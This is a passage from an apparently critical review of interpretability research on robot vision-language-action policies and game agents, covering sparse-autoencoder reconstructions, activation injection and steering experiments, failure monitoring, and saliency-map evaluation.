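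The way OpenVLA produces its actions probably explains the rest. For each of the seven tokens in a command, it scores every possible value and picks the highest. A small error in the activations has no effect if the same value still scores highest, but if another value overtakes it, the command jumps. Each later token also depends on the ones before it, so one wrong token can throw off the rest of the command. An error at layer 16 has half the network left in which to grow before the values are scored, whereas layer 31 is right before the output.

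The closed loop then makes the problem worse. Jin and colleagues report that failed rollouts typically fell to near-zero actions and stayed there. When the arm doesn't move, the camera image stays the same, which leads to the same near-zero action. Recorded data doesn't show this cycle, just as it didn't show the motionless arm in Cowling's tests.

Grant and colleagues had the same problem. Copies that captured 87–96% of the variance reduced the original OpenVLA to 0% success at every layer except the last. They then switched to OpenVLA-OFT, a version with the same 7-billion-parameter backbone that outputs continuous numbers, and report 99.2% success with an SAE in place. They conclude that the form of the actions decides whether SAEs can be used. The comparison suggests this, but OpenVLA-OFT also differs in its training and outputs eight actions at a time. The 99.2% also looks like a favorable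 case, since the average over all layers and tasks was 80.1%, compared with 95.4% for the unaltered policy. Continuous actions also don't guarantee high success. X-VLA has them, but copies with an error of under 1% cut its success from 95.2% to 50.6%.

These results are compatible with the theory, even though it predicts slower growth in loss for discrete actions. The theorems take the rate of wrong actions as given and bound how the loss grows from there. In OpenVLA, a small error in the activations probably produces a high rate of wrong actions to begin with, and even linear growth is then enough to ruin every episode.

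### Fifty positions and one average

Grant and colleagues found another way for a good copy to fail. $\pi_{0.5}$ computes 50 future actions in one forward pass, and each has its own position in the activations. An SAE can copy each position separately, or it can copy their average and write the result into all 50, which takes less compute. In the motor part of $\pi_{0.5}$, the averaged version captured over 95% of the variance in the averages it was trained on, but success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The positions differ because they belong to different phases of a movement, such as approaching an object and closing on it. With the same activations at every position, the policy can no longer distinguish those phases. An SAE trained on averages can still score well because averaging removes these differences from the data it has to copy.

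The damage depends heavily on the policy:

| Policy | Unaltered | Each position copied | Average copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Grant and colleagues infer that the last three policies have nearly the same activations at every position. That explains why averaging the activations does little harm in these policies, but not why X-VLA does so much better with averaged activations than with activations copied position by position.

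In $\pi_{0.5}$, even the position-by-position copy did the most harm on the long tasks, where it lowered performance by 15.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 to 10.1 in the three groups of shorter tasks. This is consistent with errors compounding, although the long tasks were also the hardest for the unaltered policy. A third kind of SAE, trained to give neighboring time steps similar features, lowered performance on the long tasks by 39.3 points while still capturing at least 97% of the variance. It had made the features of adjacent steps nearly identical, which again blurred the phases.

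How the researcher writes the copy back matters as much as the copy itself. All of these figures come from replacing the original activations with the copy. The alternative, residual write-back, adds only the decoded change in the features to the original activations: $h' = h + D(z') - D(z)$.

Grant and colleagues tested residual write-back with averaged SAEs on three policies, in one matched setting each, but did not test it on $\pi_{0.5}$. The success rate rose from 0.0% to 73.3% in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% in GR00T N1.5, and from 3.3% to 100.0% in X-VLA. Replacement must have worked unusually badly in the settings chosen for GR00T and X-VLA, because both policies tolerated it well on average.

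Residual write-back restores success because, if the researcher changes no features, $z' = z$, the SAE's two reconstructions cancel, and the policy runs on its original activations. High success under residual write-back is therefore no evidence that the SAE has captured what the policy uses, which only replacement tests. Jin and colleagues used replacement to choose a layer and residual edits to test the features they had ranked.

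### Edits that fade, last or grow

If deviations compound, an edit early in an episode should do more damage than a late one. Grant and colleagues found this in GR00T N1.5 when they removed SAE features during part of an episode, in tasks that the policy otherwise always completed. Success fell to 70.3% when they removed the features early, and to about 86% when they did so in the middle or late. Removing them for the whole episode gave 69.5%, hardly worse than early removal alone. Early removal lowered success by 44 percentage points on tasks of roughly 300 steps and by 27 on tasks of about 108. Compounding could explain these results, but so could the policy settling on an object or a route early on. The pattern isn't universal, since $\pi_{0.5}$ was most sensitive to steering while it was carrying an object.

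A cleaner way to see how long an effect lasts is to make a single edit and let the model keep running. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *RolloutFaith* with world models, networks that predict the next camera image or game frame from the previous ones and the agent's actions. Although a world model isn't a policy, it also runs in a loop, because it builds each prediction on its earlier ones. The researchers let the model make four predictions, edited its activations during the fifth, and let it continue for eight more steps. They also ran a second branch with the same actions and random noise but no edit, so any difference between the branches comes from the edit.

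The study's strongest edit replaces the model's activation with the one it would have computed from the real image at that moment. This patch requires knowing the right answer, so it serves as a reference rather than a practical repair. In one run of the world model STORM on the platform game CoinRun, the patch raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, lower than before the patch. But the unedited branch had fallen to 61.3% by then, so the patched branch was still almost nine points more accurate. A researcher who compared the patched model only with its own earlier accuracy would have concluded that the effect was gone.

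Yao and colleagues chose that run because the repair and the decline were easy to see. For the averages they use two measures. Let $q^{m}(h)$ be the quality of the prediction $h$ steps after edit $m$, and $q^{0}(h)$ the quality in the unedited branch. The immediate and sustained semantic gains are

$$\text{ISG} = \mathbb{E}\big[q^{m}(0) - q^{0}(0)\big], \qquad \text{SSG@}H = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(q^{m}(h) - q^{0}(h)\big)\Big],$$

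where the sum leaves out the few frames that cannot be scored. The reference patch gave these gains, in percentage points, with $H = 8$:

| World model | Crafter, immediate / sustained | Cartpole, immediate / sustained | CoinRun, immediate / sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 15.23 / 10.76 | 5.97 / 9.01 | 7.62 / 4.14 |
| DreamerV3 | 2.71 / 1.24 | 0.52 / 0.92 | 1.06 / 1.20 |
| STORM | 8.32 / 3.62 | 12.05 / 8.90 | 6.17 / 3.35 |

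Quality is measured differently in each task (correct tiles in the survival game Crafter, overlap with the true outline of the cart and pole in Cartpole), so only figures within a column are comparable. The benefit outlasted the edit in all nine cases, though it was smaller afterwards in six and larger in three. The gain can grow even when the edited prediction isn't improving, because the unedited branch may be getting worse faster.

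The mathematics behind this is a many-dimensional version of $\lambda$. For a small edit that changes the model's state by $\delta x_0$, the change $h$ steps later is approximately

$$\delta x_h \approx J_{h-1} J_{h-2} \cdots J_0\, \delta x_0,$$

where the matrix $J_k$ describes how a small change in the state at step $k$ alters the state at step $k+1$. If every $J_k$ shrinks all changes by at least some fixed factor, the effect fades geometrically. If some of them stretch or rotate changes, the effect can persist, grow, or turn from helpful to harmful. The matrices also depend on the actions, so the same edit may last longer in one episode than in another.

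The edit with the best immediate effect may therefore not have the best lasting one. Yao and colleagues tested this by training two versions of LoReFT, an editor that learns a small correction to the activations. One was trained to improve the edited prediction itself, and the other to improve the four predictions after it. For DIAMOND on Cartpole, the version trained on later predictions gained only 0.34 points immediately but an average of 3.24 over the next eight steps, while the other gained 0.02 and 0.32. Screening edits by their immediate effect would probably have ruled out both. Training on later predictions improved the sustained gain in only five of the nine cases, though, and it made DIAMOND's predictions worse on CoinRun.

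### What carries an effect forward

After the edit stops, the two branches can have different futures only if some part of the model's state still differs between them. To find out which part, Yao and colleagues reset one part of the state to its unedited value one step after the edit, then checked how much of the gain remained 9 to 24 steps after the edit.

DIAMOND generates each frame from the previous four and has no other memory. With the reference patch on Crafter, the later gain was 5.43 points. It fell to 0.01 when the researchers reset the newest frame, but was still 5.40 when they reset the three older ones. DreamerV3 combines a freshly sampled description of the scene with a recurrent memory that it updates at every step. On Cartpole, the LoReFT editor trained on later predictions had a later gain of 4.95 points. The gain was still 4.77 when the researchers reset the sampled description,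 but only 0.28 when they reset the memory. The edit entered through the description, but its effect moved into the memory within one step. In STORM, which keeps a history of earlier steps, the effect of the reference patch on Cartpole was spread across the sampled description and the history. The gain fell from 5.54 to 2.44 when the researchers reset the description and to 2.74 when they reset the history.

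Resetting both parts reproduced the unedited future exactly, which confirms that nothing else carried the effect. Resetting only one part is harder to interpret, because it combines pieces of two histories into a state the model might never reach on its own. Yao and colleagues checked for this in three of the nine cases by repeating the resets after random edits of equal size. In five of twelve comparisons, including the DreamerV3 result on memory, the reset clearly removed more of the gain after the real edit than after the random one, and the other seven were inconclusive.

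In a policy's rollout, an edit's effect can also persist through the world, because an edited policy acts differently and its actions change its surroundings. Yao and colleagues excluded this possibility by giving both branches the same actions. Once an edit has stopped and any actions already computed have run out, a robot policy with no memory between forward passes keeps no trace of the edit in its activations, but a cup that the arm knocked over in the meantime is still lying there.

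## What full-episode interventions showed in robot policies

Many robot policies fail when someone moves an object by a few centimeters. Grant and colleagues begin with a policy that learned from demonstrations to put a can of soup into a basket. When the basket is five centimeters further to the left, the policy drops the soup on the floor, even though the instruction is the same and the basket is in plain view. The policy may be aiming at the basket inaccurately, or it may be repeating a movement toward the basket's old position. Both would look the same from outside if the basket hadn't moved.

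To tell them apart, Grant and colleagues studied five VLAs and, for comparison, ACT, a small policy with no language input. The VLAs range from SmolVLA, with 450 million parameters, to OpenVLA-OFT, with 7 billion. The study took more than 420,000 rollouts, nearly all in simulation. The experiment behind its main claim used about 7,200 of them.

### One task's activations in another task's scene

That experiment is cross-task injection. The policy receives the scene and instruction of task B, while the injected activations come from task A. If those activations encode something like "fetch the cup", the policy might look for a suitable object in the new scene. If they encode a path, the arm should follow it regardless of what is in front of it.

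The main measure is the override rate, which leaves out near-ties. How much that exclusion matters varies a lot between policies:

| Policy | Episodes | Success at its own task | Override, near-ties left out | Override, near-ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
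| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% (different measure) |
| ACT | 10 | 70.0% | 0.0% | – |

All five VLAs largely stopped doing their own task, but only $\pi_{0.5}$ switched to the other task by nearly every measure. The whole path of its gripper was closer to the recorded task in 90.7% of 270 episodes from one group of tasks and 86.4% of 44 from another. The long tasks were the exception, as reported above. X-VLA's 99.8% covers only the 40% of its steps that are not near-ties. OpenVLA-OFT had an override rate of 97.0% in one group of tasks, yet the robot still completed its own task in 19.7% of the episodes.

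GR00T's two figures differ for another reason, since near-ties make up only 5.6% of its steps. The 6.7% comes from comparing how the gripper moved in only 180 episodes, while the 57.0% comes from comparing the commands. The 57.0% is also an average over groups of tasks whose figures range from 33.3% to 85.6%. It's hard to say from these results whether GR00T follows the recorded task at all.

Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's low override rate to its architecture, in which the layers that generate actions alternate between using information from the vision-language model and processing the actions. But their code could not overwrite SmolVLA's full activations. It replaced only what one component of each layer adds to them. This weaker intervention could produce a lower override rate even if the architecture had no effect.

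The comparison between SmolVLA's two parts is fairer, since the same limit applies to both. Injecting into the part that generates actions gave an override rate of 78.6%, against 25.6% for the vision-language part. The arm failed by reaching for the wrong place in the first case, and tended to stall until time ran out in the second. On MetaWorld, a second set of simulated tasks, SmolVLA mostly kept to its own behavior, with an override rate of 12.4%.

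ACT doesn't belong in the comparison because injection never changed its actions. Its results are those of an unaltered policy run from ten starting states. The evidence about injection therefore comes from five policies, not the six given in the study's conclusion.

### What the controls rule out

The results from injecting random directions into $\pi_{0.5}$, which Grant and colleagues did in the experiment described earlier, count against the idea that any large disturbance throws a policy onto some familiar path. Of 50 episodes, 22% resembled the recorded task, 42% the robot's own task, and 36% neither. In a repeat with 200 episodes, the override rate was 45.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

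To measure how unusual the injected activations were, they fitted a distribution to activations from six tasks and computed how far other samples were from its center, scaled by the distribution's natural spread. At layer 16, injected samples from other tasks had an average distance of 46.9, compared with 18.0 for samples from ordinary rollouts. Only 0.4% of the injected samples fell within the range that holds 95% of the ordinary ones, so the injection puts the network in a state it would not normally reach in that scene. But the random directions were at least as far from the center and did not redirect the arm, so distance alone can't explain the effect.

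These controls show that the content of the recording matters. They don't show what that content is, but for $\pi_{0.5}$ it is in effect the motor command. The researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17 of its action expert, the part that generates motor commands, at all 50 action positions. Layer 17 is the last of the action expert's 18 layers, which are numbered from 0, and after it the network only converts the activations into a command. Replacing that layer's output with a recording therefore also replaces the command with a recorded one, and nothing the camera sees can change it.

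The noise mismatch described earlier confirms this. If $\pi_{0.5}$ starts from the recording's own noise, it reproduces the recorded action exactly. With fresh noise, the command is

$$a = a_{\text{recorded}} + (\epsilon_{\text{new}} - \epsilon_{\text{recorded}}),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise from which the policy begins. The scene does not appear in the formula. The 99.6% is therefore mostly a measure of how thoroughly the researchers took control of the arm, and a policy that understood cups and baskets perfectly would have scored about the same.

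This also explains why more fine-tuning data did not weaken the effect. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations, and each time the robot followed the recorded task in all 54 test episodes. The result is less impressive than it looks because nothing the policy had learned about the new scene could have affected its commands.

The outcome of the partial injections was less certain in advance, because the live activations still contributed. In the half-strength test described earlier, nearly every episode still followed the recorded task. However, the recording's share was probably more than half. The researchers blended at two successive layers, and since most of layer 16's output carries over into layer 17, the final share may be closer to three quarters.

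How far the objection applies to the other policies depends on which layers and positions the researchers overwrote. In OpenVLA-OFT, they overwrote several layers individually, from the first to the last, and also all layers together.

### The physical arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the injection on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, with a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. Without intervention, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 160 of 210 rollouts. For the injection, they used two of the tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a gray block on a blue one.

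When the instruction asked for the toy and the injected activations came from the stacking task, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 rollouts. When the instruction asked for stacking and the activations came from the toy task, the arm reached for the toy first in all 26 rollouts and put it in the bowl in 18. The other eight diverged only after the gripper failed to hold the toy. Without injection, the arm did the task it had not been asked to do in 0 of 49 rollouts. With random directions, it did so in 1 of 48.

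In the displaced-object trials described earlier, the arm always went to the object's old position and usually closed its gripper on nothing. Moving the object about one centimeter was enough to make the grasp fail. When two blocks were swapped, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong color order.

The robot experiments used the same setup as the simulation, with the last layer overwritten, but the researchers also reused the recorded noise. The arm was therefore replaying recorded commands and could not have gone to the moved object, even if the policy normally tracks objects well. The policy apparently does track them, at least over this distance, because it reached the object in its new place when run without injection and with the instruction for the recorded task. Grant and colleagues report this result and correctly conclude that the fixed coordinates belong to the injected activations.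 This weakens the broader claim that the policy itself replays a path to remembered coordinates.

### Which coordinates?

Grant and colleagues describe the injected path as tied to absolute positions in the workspace, but concede that positions relative to the scene would also fit their data. They suggest shifting the entire simulated world to distinguish between the two explanations, but did not try this.

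A third possibility is that the arm is repeating a series of displacements. In simulation, $\pi_{0.5}$'s commands are displacements, such as "move 1 cm forward", so an arm that repeats the same series from the same starting pose ends up at the same absolute coordinates, even if the policy doesn't represent any coordinates. Starting the arm 10 cm to one side would distinguish this from the use of workspace coordinates, because the repeated displacements would then end 10 cm to that side. But because the last layer is overwritten, neither test would show how the policy represents space without that intervention.

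The better evidence for remembered positions comes from rollouts with no injection. Grant and colleagues cite results in which $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate falls from 92–98% to 8–38% on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves the objects in the LIBERO tasks. They found a similar pattern on one long task, where $\pi_{0.5}$ failed from all 25 starting states in one range but succeeded from 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighboring ranges. X-VLA and SmolVLA failed from the same 25 states, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeded from 23 of them. This looks like trouble with a particular object layout rather than a general lack of skill. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, in which $\pi_{0.5}$'s arm usually went to an object's old place, also supports remembered positions, and it used recorded activations only when the researchers blocked a route.

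The arm on the real table, however, did reach the displaced object. The two $\pi_{0.5}$ policies were fine-tuned on different data, and the tests moved objects in different ways, so there may be no single answer for $\pi_{0.5}$ in general.

### Instructions that leave a trace and instructions that matter

Grant and colleagues also tested how much the instruction influences behavior. They gave policies the correct instruction, an empty one, a negated one ("don't pick up X"), one about manner ("move slowly"), one that named another object, or one that changed halfway through. Their probes identified these types with over 99% accuracy, though the only figure they list for this test is 99.3%, for $\pi_{0.5}$. Simple cues may be enough for the probes to do this, such as the length of an empty instruction or the "don't" in a negated one.

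Rollouts show how much the policy depends on the text. These are success rates with the correct and with an empty instruction, in two groups of LIBERO tasks:

| Policy | Object tasks, correct → empty | Goal tasks, correct → empty |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% → 96.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% → 60.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | 97.0% → 0.0% |
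| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0.0% | – |

The goal tasks all take place in the same scene, so the image can't show which one the robot should do. The image reveals more in the object tasks. Every policy tested on both groups lost more performance on the goal tasks, which supports Grant and colleagues' view that language matters mainly where vision leaves the task ambiguous. But the size of the loss varied widely between policies. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's performance on the object tasks barely changed, while SmolVLA failed in all 500 episodes.

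A policy can also need an instruction without following what it says. When the researchers told $\pi_{0.5}$ *not* to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 rollouts, compared with 86.7% under the normal instruction. Changing only the object's name had no detectable effect on where the arm ended up, in 220 rollouts on object tasks and 180 on goal tasks. But replacing the whole instruction with one for a different goal task reduced success at the original task from 91.5% to 0.0%. A plausible explanation is that the policy uses a familiar instruction to select a learned task and is mostly insensitive to what the individual words mean.

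Grant and colleagues go further and claim that visual context dominates, based partly on a rescue experiment on $\pi_{0.5}$. They left the instruction empty and injected activations recorded under the correct instruction into the vision-language part of the network. Success on the goal tasks rose from 6% to 80%, with 50 rollouts per condition. But this part of the network processes the images and the instruction together, so the recorded activations contain information about both, and the rescue does not show that vision alone is enough.

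Their narrower edits are more informative. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the researchers added the direction described earlier at layer 2 of the vision-language part, while the rest of the network kept processing the current scene. This largely restored success under a filler instruction. A related edit, computed separately for each word position, worked in 50 of 90 rollouts for X-VLA and 93 of 100 for GR00T, compared with 3 and 10 for random edits of equal size. It also worked in 26 of 50 for SmolVLA, where the single direction that was enough for $\pi_{0.5}$ failed completely. OpenVLA-OFT did not respond. So in four of the five VLAs, information about the instruction selects the task. However, the edits came from rollouts in the same scene with the objects in the same places, so they can't show whether the selected "goal" is an object or a location. Repeating them with a moved object would test this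 much better than the full injection does.

In another experiment, information that could be read from the policy's activations may have had little influence on its behavior. Grant and colleagues identified the 20 of 1,024 dimensions in $\pi_{0.5}$'s last action layer that best distinguished four goal tasks, with 71.9% accuracy using three combinations of dimensions. They then injected the values of only those 20 dimensions from another task. The robot still completed its own task every time in three of five task pairs, and 67% of the time in a fourth. They interpret this as a separation between the goal and the movement, but the result would look the same if the policy did not use those dimensions at that point.

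### A study of language without rollouts

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined the same question with finer changes of wording but without rollouts. They sampled 10,000 steps at random from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instructions in five ways: synonyms, more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions ("left" for "right"), objects that were not in the scene, and no text at all.

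For each altered instruction, they restored the activations from the original instruction one layer at a time and measured how the error of the predicted action changed. This is activation patching on recorded data. Because it requires a new forward pass for every layer, they first used attribution patching, a cheaper approximation that multiplies the difference in activations by the gradient of the error:

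$$\text{effect}(\ell) \approx (a_\ell^{\text{original}} - a_\ell^{\text{altered}})^\top \nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{altered}}} M.$$

In GR00T N1.7, a later version of the GR00T policy above, the approximation agreed closely with real patching (a correlation of 0.95). In $\pi_{0.5}$ the correlation was only 0.09. For reversed directions, the approximation predicted effects near zero or slightly positive at several layers where patching found clearly negative ones. Using gradients to choose which layers of $\pi_{0.5}$ to test with rollouts could therefore select the wrong layers.

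Both policies reacted strongly to missing instructions and reversed directions, but much less to synonyms. Naming an absent object had little effect on $\pi_{0.5}$ and about the same effect on GR00T as using a synonym. The $\pi_{0.5}$ result fits the rollouts in which the object's name didn't influence where the arm went.

But Wulff and Cangelosi scored every prediction against the original demonstration, which limits what one can conclude. If the demonstrator moved left and the altered instruction says "right", the score worsens whether the policy obeys or is merely confused by the unfamiliar wording. They acknowledge that their results show that language influences the policy, not that the policy uses it correctly, and name closed-loop rollouts as one way to test this. Grant and colleagues used rollouts, which can measure task success where recorded steps cannot, and found that an empty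 instruction lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s success on the same group of long tasks from 86.4% to 56.6%.

### Steering speed, height and the choice of object

Other researchers keep the task the same and try to change how the robot performs it. In the earliest study considered here, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose output weights favor words such as "fast", "slow" or "up" when projected onto the model's vocabulary. They then held groups of these neurons at a constant value while the policy ran.

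The simulation experiments used OpenVLA on ten long tasks, with 10 rollouts per task for each combination of group size and intervention strength. The gripper moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. All ten comparisons were statistically significant at p < 0.001, but effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so the fast group had no practical advantage in at least one comparison. Displacement also doesn't measure whether the robot was still performing its task. When Babu and colleagues later tried to speed up OpenVLA's arm in a similar way, the robot almost never completed its tasks.

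Häon and colleagues also steered a related policy, $\pi_0$-FAST, on a real arm. In 10 rollouts per condition, steering the "low" neurons lowered the highest point the arm reached while carrying a toy penguin. Steering the "high" neurons made little difference, and steering random neurons gave results much like no intervention. To test speed, they computed the steered commands at each step but executed only the unsteered ones, then compared the sizes of the commands. Steering the "slow" neurons gave smaller commands, but this result is open-loop because the robot never executed them.

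Jin and colleagues tried the same method on a two-color task. They told a fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ controlling a real arm to approach "the chips" and activated neurons associated with either red or yellow. Over 10 rollouts per condition, neither set moved the arm consistently toward its color, and the results overlapped with those from activating random neurons. Naming the color in the instruction worked better. This suggests that a neuron's association with a word is weak evidence about its effect on an arm's movement. It isn't a failed replication of the original experiment, because the policy, robot and concept were all different.

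Two studies from 2026 steered $\pi_{0.5}$'s choice of object on physical robots. Buurmeijer and colleagues, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a linear probe to read a property from the activations, then made the smallest change to the activations that brought the property to the desired value. This changed the robot's grasp and the object it chose. Swann and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, steered the choice with SAE features while the instruction was empty. Grant and colleagues object that neither design can distinguish an object from its usual location, because the two occur together in the training data, so any direction learned from it mixes them. The objection is a good one, but as we have seen, it also applies to their own injections.

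### Deleting features, and a bowl lifted higher

To compare several ways of choosing SAE features, Jin and colleagues deleted the chosen features one at a time for whole rollouts. In OpenVLA, deleting features whose activity changed at key moments of the movement lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Deleting the features that were most active over the task lowered it only to 63.5%, and deleting random features made no difference.

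In $\pi_{0.5}$, the effect of deleting a feature depended on where in the model the feature was, and hardly at all on the choice of method. Deleting any single feature in the vision-language part left success within about three points of normal. In the action expert, deleting a selected feature reduced success to between 0% and 15.2% at every layer tested, while deleting random features left it between 73.0% and 95.7%. The selected features change at moments of grasping or releasing, but they seem to take part in something that many movements share rather than only in those two actions, because deleting features chosen for one task lowered success about as much on another, both here and in OpenVLA.

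The 6.1 cm increase in bowl lift reported earlier, which did not affect success, comes from the same study. Jin and colleagues scaled six features of the action expert, three selected and three random, in each of two bowl-placing tasks. That increase came from scaling one feature in the first task. In the second, amplifying another feature by half increased the lift by 7.2 cm, and the robot succeeded in all 20 trials.

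The first of these features was a random one included as a control, and it had one of the two clearest effects in the experiment. So the result shows that a single feature can change the height of a lift without ruining the task, but it does not support the method for finding such features. Picking the best of six candidates after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate the effect.

Jin and colleagues suppressed features in a $\pi_{0.5}$ policy controlling a real robot arm. The policy had learned to approach red or yellow chips on request. Stronger suppression at the last layer of the action expert left the gripper further from the requested chips. Results from earlier layers were noisier. The researchers limited the suppression strength because stronger edits had made the simulated arm unstable, and an unstable real arm could injure someone.

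### A direction that predicts one movement and causes the opposite

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a method that monitors a policy's SAE features during a rollout and raises an alarm when they depart from the pattern of successful episodes. On $\pi_{0.5}$, MIND caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful episodes, while a monitor that used the full activations caught 95% with 6% false alarms. Explaining the failures was less successful. For OpenVLA, a language model given the record of active features identified the correct type of failure in 15 of 48 cases.

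Such explanations make sense only if the features are named reliably. Swann and colleagues had concluded that most features in these policies are memorized, responding only to a narrow set of episodes. At most one in ten was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in two hundred. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this result to the procedure, which averaged the activations over all positions before training the SAE and relied on a person to name the features. They instead trained on each position separately and set the naming rule in advance. For instance, they named a feature "about to move up" only if the robot was about to move up at least 90% of the time when the feature was active, and only if the same held on episodes not used to choose the name. Many features passed, which suggests that the earlier conclusion was at least partly a result of the method.

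They then held named features at 1.5 times their highest recorded value during rollouts of OpenVLA, on a task that was not in the SAE's training data. They tested 14 combinations of a movement and a group of tasks, each from six to eight starting states. In 12 of them, the share of steps on which the robot moved in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Where the researchers measured a distance, the arm ended 5 to 22 cm from its usual position after twenty steps. Other features held at the same multiple, and random directions of equal size, never raised the share by more than 8 percentage points. Six to eight starting states are too few to estimate the percentages precisely, but they are enough to detect an effect this large.

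In $\pi_{0.5}$, by contrast, holding the feature named "about to move along $+x$" (one horizontal direction) at a high value reduced the share of steps that moved along $+x$ from 36% to 6%, whereas random features raised it to 48%. The feature accurately predicted movement along $+x$, but holding it high moved the arm the other way.

Ahmed and colleagues computed the gradient of the action, the direction in the activations that most increases movement along $+x$. All nine named features they tested pointed somewhat against the corresponding gradient, with cosines between −0.08 and −0.26. Ordinary linear probes trained on the same decisions did too, so the mismatch was not specific to the SAE. They attribute this to how $\pi_{0.5}$ encodes its decisions but don't explain further. These features may track the half-finished action that the policy is refining from noise. The network outputs a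 correction to that action, so if the action already appears to go far enough along $+x$, the correction in that direction would be smaller.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the same edit open-loop, on fixed inputs, and closed-loop, in rollouts. On fixed inputs, three features that pointed along the gradient shifted the predicted action toward $+x$ in proportion to their strength, at nearly equal rates (0.0061 to 0.0064 per unit). Based on their activity, the closest label for these features would have been the opposite, "$-x$", though the match was too weak for them to be labeled. When the researchers held one of the features at a high value in rollouts, the share of steps along $+x$ rose from 36% to 100%, while random features lowered it to 22%. The open-loop test therefore predicted the direction correctly, which the label would not have done, but it did not show that task success would fall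 from 100% to zero. The number of rollouts behind these last figures is not stated, but an arm that moves the same way at every step cannot complete the task of putting a bowl on a plate.

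## Testing explanations of agents that play Atari and other games

Researchers were explaining video-game agents for years before they turned to robot policies, mostly with saliency maps. An early example is *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018), which first appeared as a preprint in 2017. Its agents had learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with the game's score as the reward. To find out which parts of the screen mattered, the researchers blurred a small patch and measured how much the policy's output changed:

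$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I_{(i,j)})\|^2.$$

Here $I$ is the current frame, $I_{(i,j)}$ is the same frame blurred around pixel $(i,j)$, and $\pi_u$ gives the network's scores for the possible actions. They repeated this across the screen and over stretches of play, then watched the maps as videos.

In SpaceInvaders, an alien lit up on the map shortly before the agent shot at it, and Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent aims at individual targets instead of firing into the crowd. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong players dig a tunnel so that the ball gets above the wall and keeps hitting bricks from there. The far left of the wall stayed lit for 70 frames, which the researchers described as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". In Pong, the map covered little besides the agent's own paddle while the ball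 approached. They took this as a sign that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that beats the built-in opponent.

These are claims about strategies, which play out over many frames, but the evidence comes from altering one frame and measuring the network's next output. The researchers did check the maps in a case where they knew the answer. They added pixels to the screen that showed an expert's most likely action, trained agents with these hints, and found that the maps helped even non-experts spot agents that were scoring well for the wrong reasons. This is a fair test of whether the maps can expose a crude shortcut, but it doesn't establish whether the Breakout agent looks for tunnels.

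### Forty-six claims, three of them tested

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. All 46 claims treated a bright region as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also included an explanation of what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did. Only three claims had any further experimental evidence. For one, the evidence was more saliency maps from additional runs of the game. For the other two, researchers altered objects in the image and observed how the agent responded.

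Some of the claims were hard to test at all. One held that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it's unclear what observation would prove that wrong. Atrey and colleagues therefore proposed a template:

$$X \text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } R, \text{ which leads to behavior } B.$$

The claim has the form "$X$ is salient, so the agent has learned $R$, which leads it to do $B$," where $X$ is a set of things a person can point to on the screen, $R$ is a representation inside the network, and $B$ is something the agent does over many frames. In Breakout, the claim might be that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognize a half-finished tunnel, which leads it to hit the ball toward the tunnel. This claim can fail in several places. For example, the network might not represent tunnels, or it might represent them but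 the agent still hits the ball elsewhere.

### Changing the pixels or changing the game

Blurring a patch of the screen changes the pixels but not the state of the game. This produces an image that the game would never draw, and a network's output on such an image may be weak evidence of how it responds to real ones. Atrey and colleagues call this a distortion. They preferred to use Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games, to change the game's variables and have the game draw the new frame.

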